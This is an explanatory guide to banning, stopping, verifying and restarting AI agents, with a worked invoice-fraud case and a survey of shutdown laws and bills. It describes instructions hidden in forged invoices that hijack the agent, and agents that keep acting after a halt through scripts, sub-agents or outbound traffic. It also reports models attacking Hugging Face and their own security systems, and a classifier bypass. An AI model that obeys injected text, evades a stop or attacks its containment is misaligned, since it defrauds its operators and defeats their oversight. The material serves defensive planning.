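> From 4 p.m. on 3 March, nobody may run version 2 of the invoice model, or any copy adapted from it, on a computer that holds company data. The model follows instructions hidden in invoices. Gareth Moss will keep one copy for the investigation, and you can ask him about exceptions. If you find another copy, tell him; nobody will blame you for having it. I will review this order on 31 March, but it stays in force until I lift it in writing.

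The order covers adapted copies because engineers often retrain or convert a model, and the new file tends to keep the original's faults. The promise not to blame people who report copies matters because people who expect to be punished won't report them.

Staff would argue over a shorter order such as "no AI in payments". One clerk might switch off the bank's fraud check, which also uses AI, while another might decide that reading invoices doesn't count as payments. Email won't reach the night shift in the warehouse or a contractor who works one day a week, so each manager should confirm by the next evening that all their staff have seen the order.

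### Finding every copy of the weights

Moss starts from an inventory that lists each model's version and owner, the agents that use it, every machine that holds a copy, and the file's fingerprint, the same kind of checksum that the payment software records.

The inference servers are the easiest place to enforce the ban. A start-up script can compute the fingerprint of the weights and block the server from starting unless that fingerprint is on a list of approved models. At 500 megabytes a second, checking a 60-gigabyte file takes two minutes. A list of approved models is safer than a list of banned ones, because changing one byte of a banned file gives it a new fingerprint that is not on the ban list.

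Next, Moss removes version 2 from shared drives and the internal store where engineers fetch models. He also has to check the company's installation scripts, in case one of them downloads version 2 whenever somebody sets up a server. Restoring a server from February's backup could also bring back the banned model. It would restore February's approved list too if the list was on that server, so Moss should keep the list on a different machine.

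Staff laptops are harder. Many companies manage them with software that can search their disks, but a search by file name may find nothing. Ollama, for example, stores weights under a name made from their fingerprint, so Moss would have to search for the fingerprint. That search would still miss a quantised copy, in which somebody has stored the weights less precisely to save space. He can find some of these by looking for very large files in the usual formats, .gguf and .safetensors.

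A search for every copy will probably still miss one. If nine copies exist and the search has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A copy may be on a USB stick, on a laptop that was switched off that day, or on an employee's own computer, which the company usually has no right to search.

So Moss should assume that a copy survives and limit what it can do. A model on a forgotten laptop can't pay anyone without a credential for the payment queue. If nobody can get such a credential without his approval, the copy can still write bad advice but can't move money.

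A ban can also lead people to use riskier tools. A clerk who loses access to the local model may paste a customer's letter into a public chatbot on her phone, sending out data that the local model kept inside the company. Brandt should therefore specify in the order what staff can use instead.

### Exceptions and expiry

Dawn Pickering, the on-call engineer, needs to run version 2 to find out how the hidden instructions got through. Moss can give her a 14-day written exception for that purpose only, limited to one machine with no network connection.

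Only the exception should end automatically. If Brandt is ill on 31 March and nobody reviews anything, Pickering's permission lapses and version 2 stays banned, which is the equivalent of failing closed. The review date still matters, because staff learn to ignore old bans when nobody remembers the reasons for them. A ban with a dozen exceptions is probably too wide, and Brandt should rewrite it.

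### Suspending a system under the EU AI Act

The law may also require an operator to stop. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons). For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act instead imposes duties to suspend, correct and report.

For example, a recruitment firm in Dublin might adapt an open-weight model to rank job applicants on its own server, which is a high-risk use. Its staff might then notice that the system ranks applicants over 55 too low.

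Article 26(5) requires the firm, as the deployer, to monitor the system against the instructions for use. If the firm has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the authority. Perez would have the firm report to both at the same time.

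Article 20 requires the provider to correct a system that breaks the Act's rules, or else withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors, deployers and importers.

The Dublin firm built the system, so it is probably the provider as well. It would then write the instructions, judge whether using the system as instructed is risky, and notify itself. Perez criticises the Act for leaving this judgement to the regulated party even when provider and deployer are separate companies. He also notes that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. When a firm has built its own system, the authority may be the only outsider to learn of the fault.

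The authority has powers of its own under Articles 79 to 82.

| Article | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | The authority orders a fix, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and restricts or bans the system if nobody complies |
| 80 | A provider has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk | The authority requires it to meet the high-risk rules |
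| 81 | Another country objects to a national measure, or the European Commission doubts it | If the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system |
| 82 | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | The authority requires all appropriate measures to remove the risk |

"Recall" includes disabling the use of a system, so an authority can order a recall to stop one that is already running. But the Act defines recall in terms of systems "made available to deployers", which less clearly covers a system that a firm built only for itself. The authority could still order the Dublin firm to make the system comply with the rules. No official may press the stop button that the Act requires in every high-risk system.

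The start dates for the high-risk duties moved in 2026 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 20 and 26 are among these duties, so until December 2027 the Dublin firm may suspend its system but Article 26 doesn't oblige it to. Perez dates Article 82 from 2 August 2026, and Articles 79 to 81 are in the same chapter. However, an authority will find few breaches to act on before the high-risk duties apply.

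### Seven instruments out of forty

The EU is unusual in having rules like these. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it. The last column below is a rough judgement about an organisation that runs open weights for its own purposes.

| Instrument | Who must or may stop what | Trigger | Could it cover a local operator? |
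|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers suspend use; providers correct or recall; authorities can restrict or ban | A risk or a breach | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a licence within 96 hours, and the licensee stops using the system | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made | Possibly, if it alters a licensed model in this way |
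| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious | Only if it serves the public |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop a service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct | Only if it serves the public |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes, since the request can go to users |
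| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order an end to a violation | An investigation that finds a breach | Only if it provides AI, or products or services that use it |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers suspend or recall; agencies can require the same | A serious incident | Probably, through the agencies' power |

Korea's older law looks the strongest for an emergency, but so many agencies share the power that Perez doubts it could work in one.

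None of the seven instruments sets out the order for stopping a system's parts, who may restart it, or what evidence they would need. Only the 2026 Chinese rules require anyone to keep the records of a stopped service. None of the instruments covers servers, processors or the power supply, and none is addressed to sites that offer models for download.

Perez acknowledges that the survey isn't exhaustive. It leaves out laws that apply to AI only incidentally, but these can still stop a system. For example, data protection authorities in the EU and the UK can ban an organisation from processing personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Perez lists the UK among the countries that had no binding AI statute in July 2026, so the wholesaler would face general laws of this kind instead.

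### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used a general law of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 also had classifiers, programs that examined each request and sent anything about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

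On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. This led Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the classifiers. It never published the directive, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

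The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the bypass, and the government validated it. Access returned on 30 June, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that current laws have almost no provisions for restoring access conditionally in this way.

The government also got a result without any order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at its request, under protest, on the strength of voluntary agreements.

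### Why nobody can recall a downloaded file

The June withdrawal worked because every request to Fable 5 went to servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June instead, and people had downloaded them at the rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 100,000 times a day, there would have been some 300,000 downloads before the order arrived. Many would have been repeat downloads, but anyone with a copy could have made more.

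Anthropic could have deleted its own copies and taken down the download page within 90 minutes, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. The new classifier wouldn't have helped much either, since anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

A regulator still has some options:

- It can order the developer to stop publishing the file. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.
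- It can try to make download sites remove the file, though it would need some other law for that. Removal slows the spread and does nothing about existing copies.
- It can ask or order cloud companies to switch off machines that run the model, if they know which machines those are.
- It can order a known operator, such as a hospital or a bank, to stop, and punish it if it doesn't.

All of these measures work best against organisations that have a known address and something to lose. The criminals the government would most want to stop, those who keep the model file on a server rented under a false name, are much harder to reach.

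A known operator can carry out an order only as well as its own controls allow. If a regulator told the wholesaler to stop using version 2, Brandt would first ring back to check that the order was genuine. Moss would then need the inventory, the approved list and the fingerprint search to carry it out, the same controls needed to enforce the company's own ban.

### Three bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, disable individual capabilities and shut the whole system down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Perez records that the bill went to a House subcommittee, and Congress had not enacted it by early October.

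Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to outside users over the internet and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The wholesaler doesn't offer its model to outside users over the internet or earn that much from it, so the bill would not cover the model even if it cost more than $100 million to develop. A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights could receive an order about the hosted version, but the order would not apply to downloaded copies.

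The government could act if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the main trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The response has to be proportionate, so officials might first order the company to reduce a model's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the weights and records.

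It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez criticises the bill for setting no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching the system back on. The bill may also not cover unreleased models, such as one of those in the Hugging Face attack, because a model that no outside user can reach doesn't seem to meet Anadolu Agency's description of the bill's scope.

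Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Kennedy says the bill applies to anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States. On that description, it would not cover a company that only uses a downloaded model. The exact text would determine whether a developer that gives its weights away is "selling" them.

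The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to addressing a local operator's problem. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September, but a week later they had still not introduced it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents, with guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. Such guidelines would clearly be relevant to the wholesaler, wherever its model runs, but they would not give anyone the power to shut anything down.

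WLRN also describes a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. A company that downloaded and deployed such a system would apparently violate the ban, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting it.

### California's emergency shutdown plan

California's executive order of September 2026 told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order doesn't require anyone to install an off switch. Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled the recommendations on 18 November.

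The experts want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, withdraw the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The power is a last resort for when the developer can't or won't contain the system.

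California has no such power yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on 26 November that Newsom's staff had drafted a bill and that he wanted it passed before he leaves office. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, legislators can't propose new bills until 7 December. That leaves them about two weeks of the 30 days in which Newsom sought action. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January.

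Accounts differ on whom the plan covers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) mentions safety standards for all AI developers, whereas UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The wholesaler is a user, so it seems to fall outside both descriptions. A firm that retrains a downloaded model might count as a developer under the broader one, so it would need to check the definitions in the bill.

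The state admits in its report that disabling models already running on independent outside servers would be hard, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, avoided the problem by covering only copies under the developer's control. Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a means of shutting down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out financial transactions or control transport. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because the developer usually knows most about a dangerous model but also loses most by stopping it, and so may wait too long.

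Paul objects that Congress doesn't yet understand the technology well enough to impose a broad rule. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would spare most small products, but they don't fully answer Paul's concern, because a prescription checker that relies on a covered model stops when the model does. The bill partly deals with this by letting the government require companies to move such services to a backup or an earlier version.

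Officials may also lack the knowledge to use the power well. Perez cites a warning by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that states may not have the expertise or resources to respond to a serious loss of control. California's plan for independent auditors who report directly to the state could help. But according to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

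Both sides can cite the June directive. To critics, it shows officials secretly using a vague power to take a product away from people worldwide. But the government did this without a shutdown law, and refusing to pass one won't stop it from doing so again. Perez proposes orders that name the activity to stop, give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and allow a prompt appeal. Such rules would have given Anthropic most of what it asked for, and they seem better than improvising or having no power to act.

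If governments can switch off hosted models but not downloaded ones, a company that fears losing its AI overnight or expects a regulator to object to what it is doing has a good reason to run its next model on its own hardware.

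## Testing the controls, confirming a stop and restarting

A regulator or Helen Brandt may order the invoice agent stopped, or an alarm may trigger the stop at 2 a.m. In each case, somebody at the wholesaler then has to check whether the agent has stopped. Staff can use the same six checks in a drill, in a real incident and before a restart.

### Six checks after a stop

| Check | Who can see it | What a clean result can miss |
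|---|---|---|
| No process: the agent program, its child processes and the inference server have gone from every machine | Engineers, logged in to each machine | A machine missing from the inventory |
| No activity on the processor: the graphics cards are idle and their memory is empty | Engineers; facilities staff, from the power reading | A small script that needs no graphics card |
| No accepted credential: every tool refuses the agent's keys | Whoever runs each tool | A key that nobody knew the agent had |
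| No traffic: nothing leaves the agent's machines | Network staff, at the firewall or switch | A second connection, such as a mobile modem |
| No job waiting: the schedules, mail queue and payment queue contain nothing that can still run | The owner of each queue | Work that another system has already accepted |
| No change outside: the bank and the suppliers see no new actions | The outsiders, so someone has to ask them | Actions that haven't appeared yet |

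Dawn Pickering, the on-call engineer, can do the first two checks herself. For the third, Gareth Moss, the IT manager, should try each of the agent's keys on something harmless, such as looking up one supplier, and expect a refusal. This check is needed because the payment software may still accept a key that a web page lists as revoked.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the usual signs of a stop prove little. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some system received the request, a process exit shows that one program ended, and a revoked token shows that its issuer no longer accepts it. None of these shows that a message another system accepted earlier has been stopped. In their simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when a run only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority at the centre, but not when the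 run also blocked the action at the receiving system. The tests were few and involved no real provider, but they support checking the payment software and the bank as well as the agent.

The mail server's outgoing queue and the recipient's queue may both be empty while a message is in transit between them. Pickering should therefore repeat all six checks after the next half-hourly payment run.

Stopping an agent can trigger other activity. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Staff who know about such a program should disable it before they stop the agent. If they don't know about it, only a second round of checks will find it.

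### Why a quiet dashboard proves little

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military AI, describes a hypothetical operator who withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows that the order was received, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated work, keeps issuing changes through another service.

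A dashboard usually displays the agent program's own status reports. Once Pickering kills that program, the reports stop, so the screen looks the same whether every process has ended or a child process is still running.

Lu recommends an independent verifier that collects its own evidence and keeps it where the agent can't alter it. It can be simple, because checking whether a process is still running takes much less skill than doing the agent's task. The wholesaler could run a short script on a separate machine that lists running processes, tests the agent's keys and counts the payments in the queue. Lu cautions that an urgent stop shouldn't wait for verification, and that a clean result covers only the conditions the verifier checked.

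The script should report one of three results, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does: stopped, not stopped, or unknown. If the firewall log is missing, the result stays "unknown" however much time passes. Eurasia Review argues that an organisation in this position should reduce the system's permissions, because the organisation has to show that it is in control. For the wholesaler, that means keeping the payment queue frozen until somebody finds the log.

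### A drill on a Saturday night

The wholesaler can test its people cheaply by setting up three dummy suppliers whose bank accounts it owns. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, Colin Reeve, the payments supervisor, gives the agent a £1 invoice from each supplier, each with a new account number. If every control fails, £3 moves between the wholesaler's own accounts.

Reeve warns Brandt and the bank but not Pickering, because a holder who expects the call will be awake with her laptop open. He also needs a code word to end the drill. Until staff hear it, they should treat the alarm as real, because a genuine fraud could start the same night.

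He times each stage separately. These invented results come from three drills, run with any automatic stop switched off. The last column shows what a real fraud would have cost at £300 a minute.

| Drill | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11 a.m., Pickering | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | £6,000 |
| Saturday, 2 a.m., Pickering | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 minutes | £7,800 |
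| Saturday, 2 a.m., Joe Tully as deputy | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 39 minutes | £11,700 |

The average is 28 minutes, just inside the half-hour between batches, but Tully, the night warehouse supervisor, took 39. Eurasia Review warns against letting an average hide delays that miss a safety deadline. Without separate timings for each stage, the company might have bought faster software. The timings showed that Tully spent most of one 18-minute stage looking for the instructions, so the company can tape a copy beside the server-room switch.

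Reeve should also time the confirmation. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. That is respectable for a research institute, but the invoice fraud costs £18,000 an hour.

A company with several agents needs to run them together when it tests its controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that starts sub-agents and is then terminated, while the sub-agents keep running unnoticed. To prevent this, Lu proposes that the system record every task an agent starts or delegates, so that the shutdown software can find and cancel them all. Staff can check that record in a drill. If the invoice agent started five tasks and the record lists four, they have found a task that the shutdown software could miss.

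SANS, which trains security staff, asks organisations how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". Organisations can only replace the credentials they know about, so Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, wants a catalogue of every service account, key and token that belongs to software. To practise, Moss could replace one agent's keys each quarter and note what breaks.

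Drills can also do harm. Disconnecting the model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks tests the fallback on the town's drinking water. Engineers there should first try the disconnection on a spare pump, and later on the real one with an operator standing beside it.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026 an article in Homeland Security News Wire proposed that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, deny AI agents access to systems until the agents pass a "stand-down drill". In this drill, the organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity.

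The article gives two reasons. First, an order to stop does little if the agent program can still use its tools. Second, based on the attack on Hugging Face, testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do, so the drill has to include agents working as a team.

The article is right that buyers can demand such a test without first settling the argument about long-term dangers. But its aim of being sure that agents "will obey an order to stop" is a poor one, because a model that obeys in a drill may not obey on another day, and no number of drills can make a buyer sure. The drill is useful because it lets staff check access and activity without trusting the model.

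### What 30 clean drills prove

Suppose a control fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 drills without a failure, the bound is about 10%. A stop control that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 drills about 4% of the time.

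| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate they still allow | Time at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2½ years |
| 100 | About 3% | 8 years |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 years |

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the emergency. Thirty drills on Tuesday mornings, with Pickering at her desk, provide almost no evidence that a stop would work on a Saturday night. Changes to the system also make earlier drills weaker evidence. Eurasia Review proposes reassessing control after a new model, an added tool, a wider permission or a change in how agents delegate work. A company that makes such changes every month may never collect 30 comparable drills.

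The company can collect many more trials of the software alone. Every night, a script could block a dummy agent at the gateway, send a request in its name and confirm that the request is refused. After 300 nights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that component's failure rate is about 1%. If an update breaks the block, the company will also know by the next morning. The script can't test whether Pickering hears her phone, so the company should use its few human drills for that.

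One failure in 30 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%, but drills are meant to find failures. Staff should fix the problem and start counting drills again from zero. If a manager rewards an unbroken record, staff will make the drills easier.

### Fewer people should be able to restart than to stop

Anyone may stop an escalator, but restarting one usually takes a key, and the keyholder first checks for people on the steps. Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard for machinery, releasing the stop button must not restart the machine by itself. Likewise, lifting a freeze on the wholesaler's payments should only make them available for Reeve or Anita Shah, the head of finance, to send.

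A needless freeze costs the company about £500, but a mistaken restart lets the fraud resume at £300 a minute, when staff may have relaxed because they think it is over. Pickering, as an engineer, can tell that the software is working properly, but not whether Shah has corrected every forged account number. The authority table therefore lets Moss lift a halt only once Shah agrees.

One objection is that the stricter the rule for restarting the agent, the more certain Pickering will want to be before she stops it. If she can stop it alone but needs two managers to restart it, she knows that a false alarm at 2 a.m. may leave suppliers waiting until the managers wake up.

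The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how much harm the wait does. If the agent is idle from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m., 720 invoices wait a few hours, and hardly any supplier will notice. In a hospital the same six hours could injure patients, and a nurse might be right to hesitate before stopping the system. The remedy in both places is to shorten the wait without giving more people the power to restart. The company can keep someone with that power on call every night and require an answer within half an hour. It can also check its drills, because longer decision times after it tightens the restart rule would mean the rule is slowing people down.

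The law gives little guidance on restarting, as Perez found, and the staged return of Fable 5 was improvised.

### From reading back to writing

*Clawed and Dangerous* makes the case for planning recovery when a system goes into service. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) would also judge agent systems by how well they support attribution, containment, revocation and repair after a failure, and by how long recovery takes. The wholesaler's plan could have six steps:

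1. Keep the evidence. Copy the logs, the saved memory and the payment queue before anyone cleans up.
2. Find the cause, or at least the permission that let the harm happen.
3. Replace every credential that the agent could reach.
4. Undo or correct what the agent did, including changes that have not yet caused a loss.
5. Check everything the agent will load when it starts.
6. Restore its abilities one at a time, from reading to writing, with a limit on volume.

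Doing the steps in this order prevents some serious mistakes. If Moss rebuilds the server before copying it, he may never learn the cause. If he installs new keys while the forger's script is still on the machine, the forger gets those too.

Even when nobody finds the cause, the company can restart if it removes the permission involved, in this case the right to edit bank details.

Shah can correct the supplier database, but she can't make a thief return money. Lu notes that a shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has already been sent out. For those effects, step 4 means telling the people affected.

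Step 5 is easy to overlook. Lu calls for checking the configuration and reviewing any persistent state the restarted system will use, such as saved instructions, shared memory and scheduled tasks. If a forged invoice made the agent write "always use the newest account number" in its memory file, a clean copy of the model will read that sentence and continue the fraud.

Moss also has to choose where the agent resumes. Starting again repeats completed work, while continuing from unverified progress can carry earlier errors forward (Zhang and Liu, 2026, *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*). The last save before the alarm, for instance, already contains two forged account numbers. Moss should therefore go back to a save from before the first forged invoice and use the bank's records to find out which payments have gone out since then.

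The agent can then return in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limit | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and list the payments it would make | No payments | A clerk has compared 300 with the invoices and found no errors |
| 2 | Queue payments, which a clerk releases one by one | 30 an hour | Half a day without a wrong payment |
| 3 | Queue payments without approval | 120 an hour | A night without a wrong payment |
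| 4 | Work through the backlog | 240 an hour | Nothing is waiting |

By the 3/n rule, an agent that makes 300 correct payments in the first stage could still have an error rate of about 1%. Forged invoices are rare, so those payments barely test whether the agent can catch them, and Moss should also feed it the forgeries from the incident.

### The backlog and the second payment

Suppose the agent is off for 30 hours, leaving 3,600 unprocessed invoices worth £5.4 million. If its two servers can together process 240 invoices an hour while 120 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 120 an hour and takes another 30 hours to clear. If the agent is cautiously limited to 30 invoices an hour, the backlog grows by 90 an hour, so the wholesaler can keep that limit for only a few hours unless clerks process the rest.

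Shah shouldn't release everything at once. A false payment is easier to miss among thousands, and the bank may block a batch many times the usual size. Some decisions will also be out of date. A supplier may have sent a credit note since, or a clerk may have paid an urgent invoice by hand. The payment software should compare each payment with current records just before sending it, and reject a second payment for the same invoice number.

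Agents can also repeat an action by accident. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) describe a refund that goes through but looks unfinished when the agent resumes work, because the confirmation was lost. Sending it again may pay the customer twice, but treating it as failed may also be wrong. In the meantime, the person who authorised the refund may have lost the right to approve it.

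The tests covered four ways of resuming, with 42 scripted sequences of events for each. The results were the same on two systems for running agents.

| On resuming, the software | Passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again, relying on the old permission | 30 of 42 | 12 duplicates |
| Checks for current permission, then sends it again | 36 of 42 | 6 duplicates |
| Sends it again under the original reference number | 31 of 42 | 9 duplicates, where the provider didn't recognise the repeat; some repeats also lacked current permission |
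| Looks up the first attempt and never sends again | 42 of 42 | Nothing, but 6 outcomes remained unknown |

Marla and Bhatnagar work for Arya.ai, which develops a platform for AI agents. They wrote the four policies, the simulated provider and the checker themselves, and the tests involved no language model, so the counts don't measure how often real agents pay twice. But they show that permission and a reference number each solve only part of the problem.

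From this they draw three questions to ask when resuming: is a new attempt allowed now, could the earlier one still go through, and is there lasting evidence of what happened? The second is easy to forget, because a payment missing from the bank's records at 2.15 may appear at 2.20. The fourth policy is right for the wholesaler. If the record is unclear, Reeve rings the bank, and the payment is held until he has an answer.

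### How OpenAI resumed its paused research

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a lot of research and had to decide what could restart. In August 2026 it also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet strengthened security controls. Astra was then an unreleased model with strong hacking skills.

Under the requirements OpenAI set out on 18 August, work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model, needs stronger isolation. Training and evaluation with tools must also run under the monitoring system with the 30-minute rule if the model is at or above a stated level of capability. The company also put more barriers between riskier work and the internet, designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough to get out. It removed shared services that attackers might exploit, reduced standing privileges and began to automate simulated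 attacks on its own defences.

The strictest requirements apply to Astra and to anything related to cyberattacks. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August because they had not yet moved to the new environments. Safety and alignment research moved first, which is sensible because it helps to decide whether the rest can resume.

OpenAI waited longer to restart its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It first used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

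OpenAI also based a test on the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never tried. OpenAI published the results as evidence about Astra's release, not as a condition for resuming research, but a local operator can use the method on a smaller scale, as when the wholesaler feeds the forged invoices to its restarted agent.

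OpenAI was right to tie the restart to stated conditions rather than a date. TechSpot complained that the company gave neither a start date for the slowdown nor a date for returning to its normal pace. Leaving out the return date seems fair, because a fixed date would have put pressure on staff to declare the work finished. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI both set the conditions and decided when it had met them. It also didn't publish how much evidence of good behaviour would be enough. The run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot happened in September, after the restart.

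The wholesaler can copy the useful part in a one-page document. For each stage, Moss writes down the conditions that must be met before the agent may move on, and Shah, who didn't build the system, decides whether they have been met.

### The wholesaler's incident log

In this invented incident, the wholesaler has the authority table, both gateways and an alarm for changed account numbers. It hasn't yet installed the automatic stop or removed the agent's permission to edit bank details. Whoever installed the agent also left a shell enabled. Each false payment is for £1,500.

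| Time | Who, and which control | What happens | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 1.53 a.m. | Nobody | Instructions hidden in a forged invoice make the agent change an account number and queue a false payment. Another follows at 1.58. | Moss finds both in the log later |
| 2.00 | Nobody | The payment software sends 60 payments, two of them false | The bank's receipt |
| 2.03 | Pickering | A third changed account number sets off the alarm on her phone | The supplier database |
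| 2.05 | Pickering | She decides to stop the agent | Finance's list has no scheduled changes |
| 2.07 | Pickering, as Shah's night deputy: **decision freeze** | She holds the next batch | The payment software marks the queue as held |
| 2.10 | Pickering: **halt** | She stops the agent program, then both inference servers | Neither program is running, and the graphics cards are idle |
| 2.12 | Pickering | She rings the bank about the two payments already sent, then Shah and Moss | The bank gives her a case number |
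| 2.15 | Pickering | A check fails: a new payment enters the queue with the agent program off | The count rises from 20 to 21 |
| 2.18 | Moss: **tool suspension** | He blocks the agent at the tool gateway and disables its identity and keys | The gateway refuses another payment at 2.19 |
| 2.22 | Moss | A second check fails: the agent's machine is sending data to an unknown address | The firewall log |
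| 2.24 | Moss: **disconnection** | He turns off the AI servers' network ports, using the separate route | Tully sees the port lights go out |
| 2.40 | Moss | He saves the memory of the agent's virtual machine and finds a script that the agent had started through the shell | The virtual machine is suspended |
| 3.05 | Pickering and Moss | They repeat all six checks and record the stop as confirmed | The bank received no batch at 2.30 or 3.00 |
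| 9.15 | Shah | She confirms the freeze in writing, and clerks start to pay urgent invoices by hand | Her signed note |
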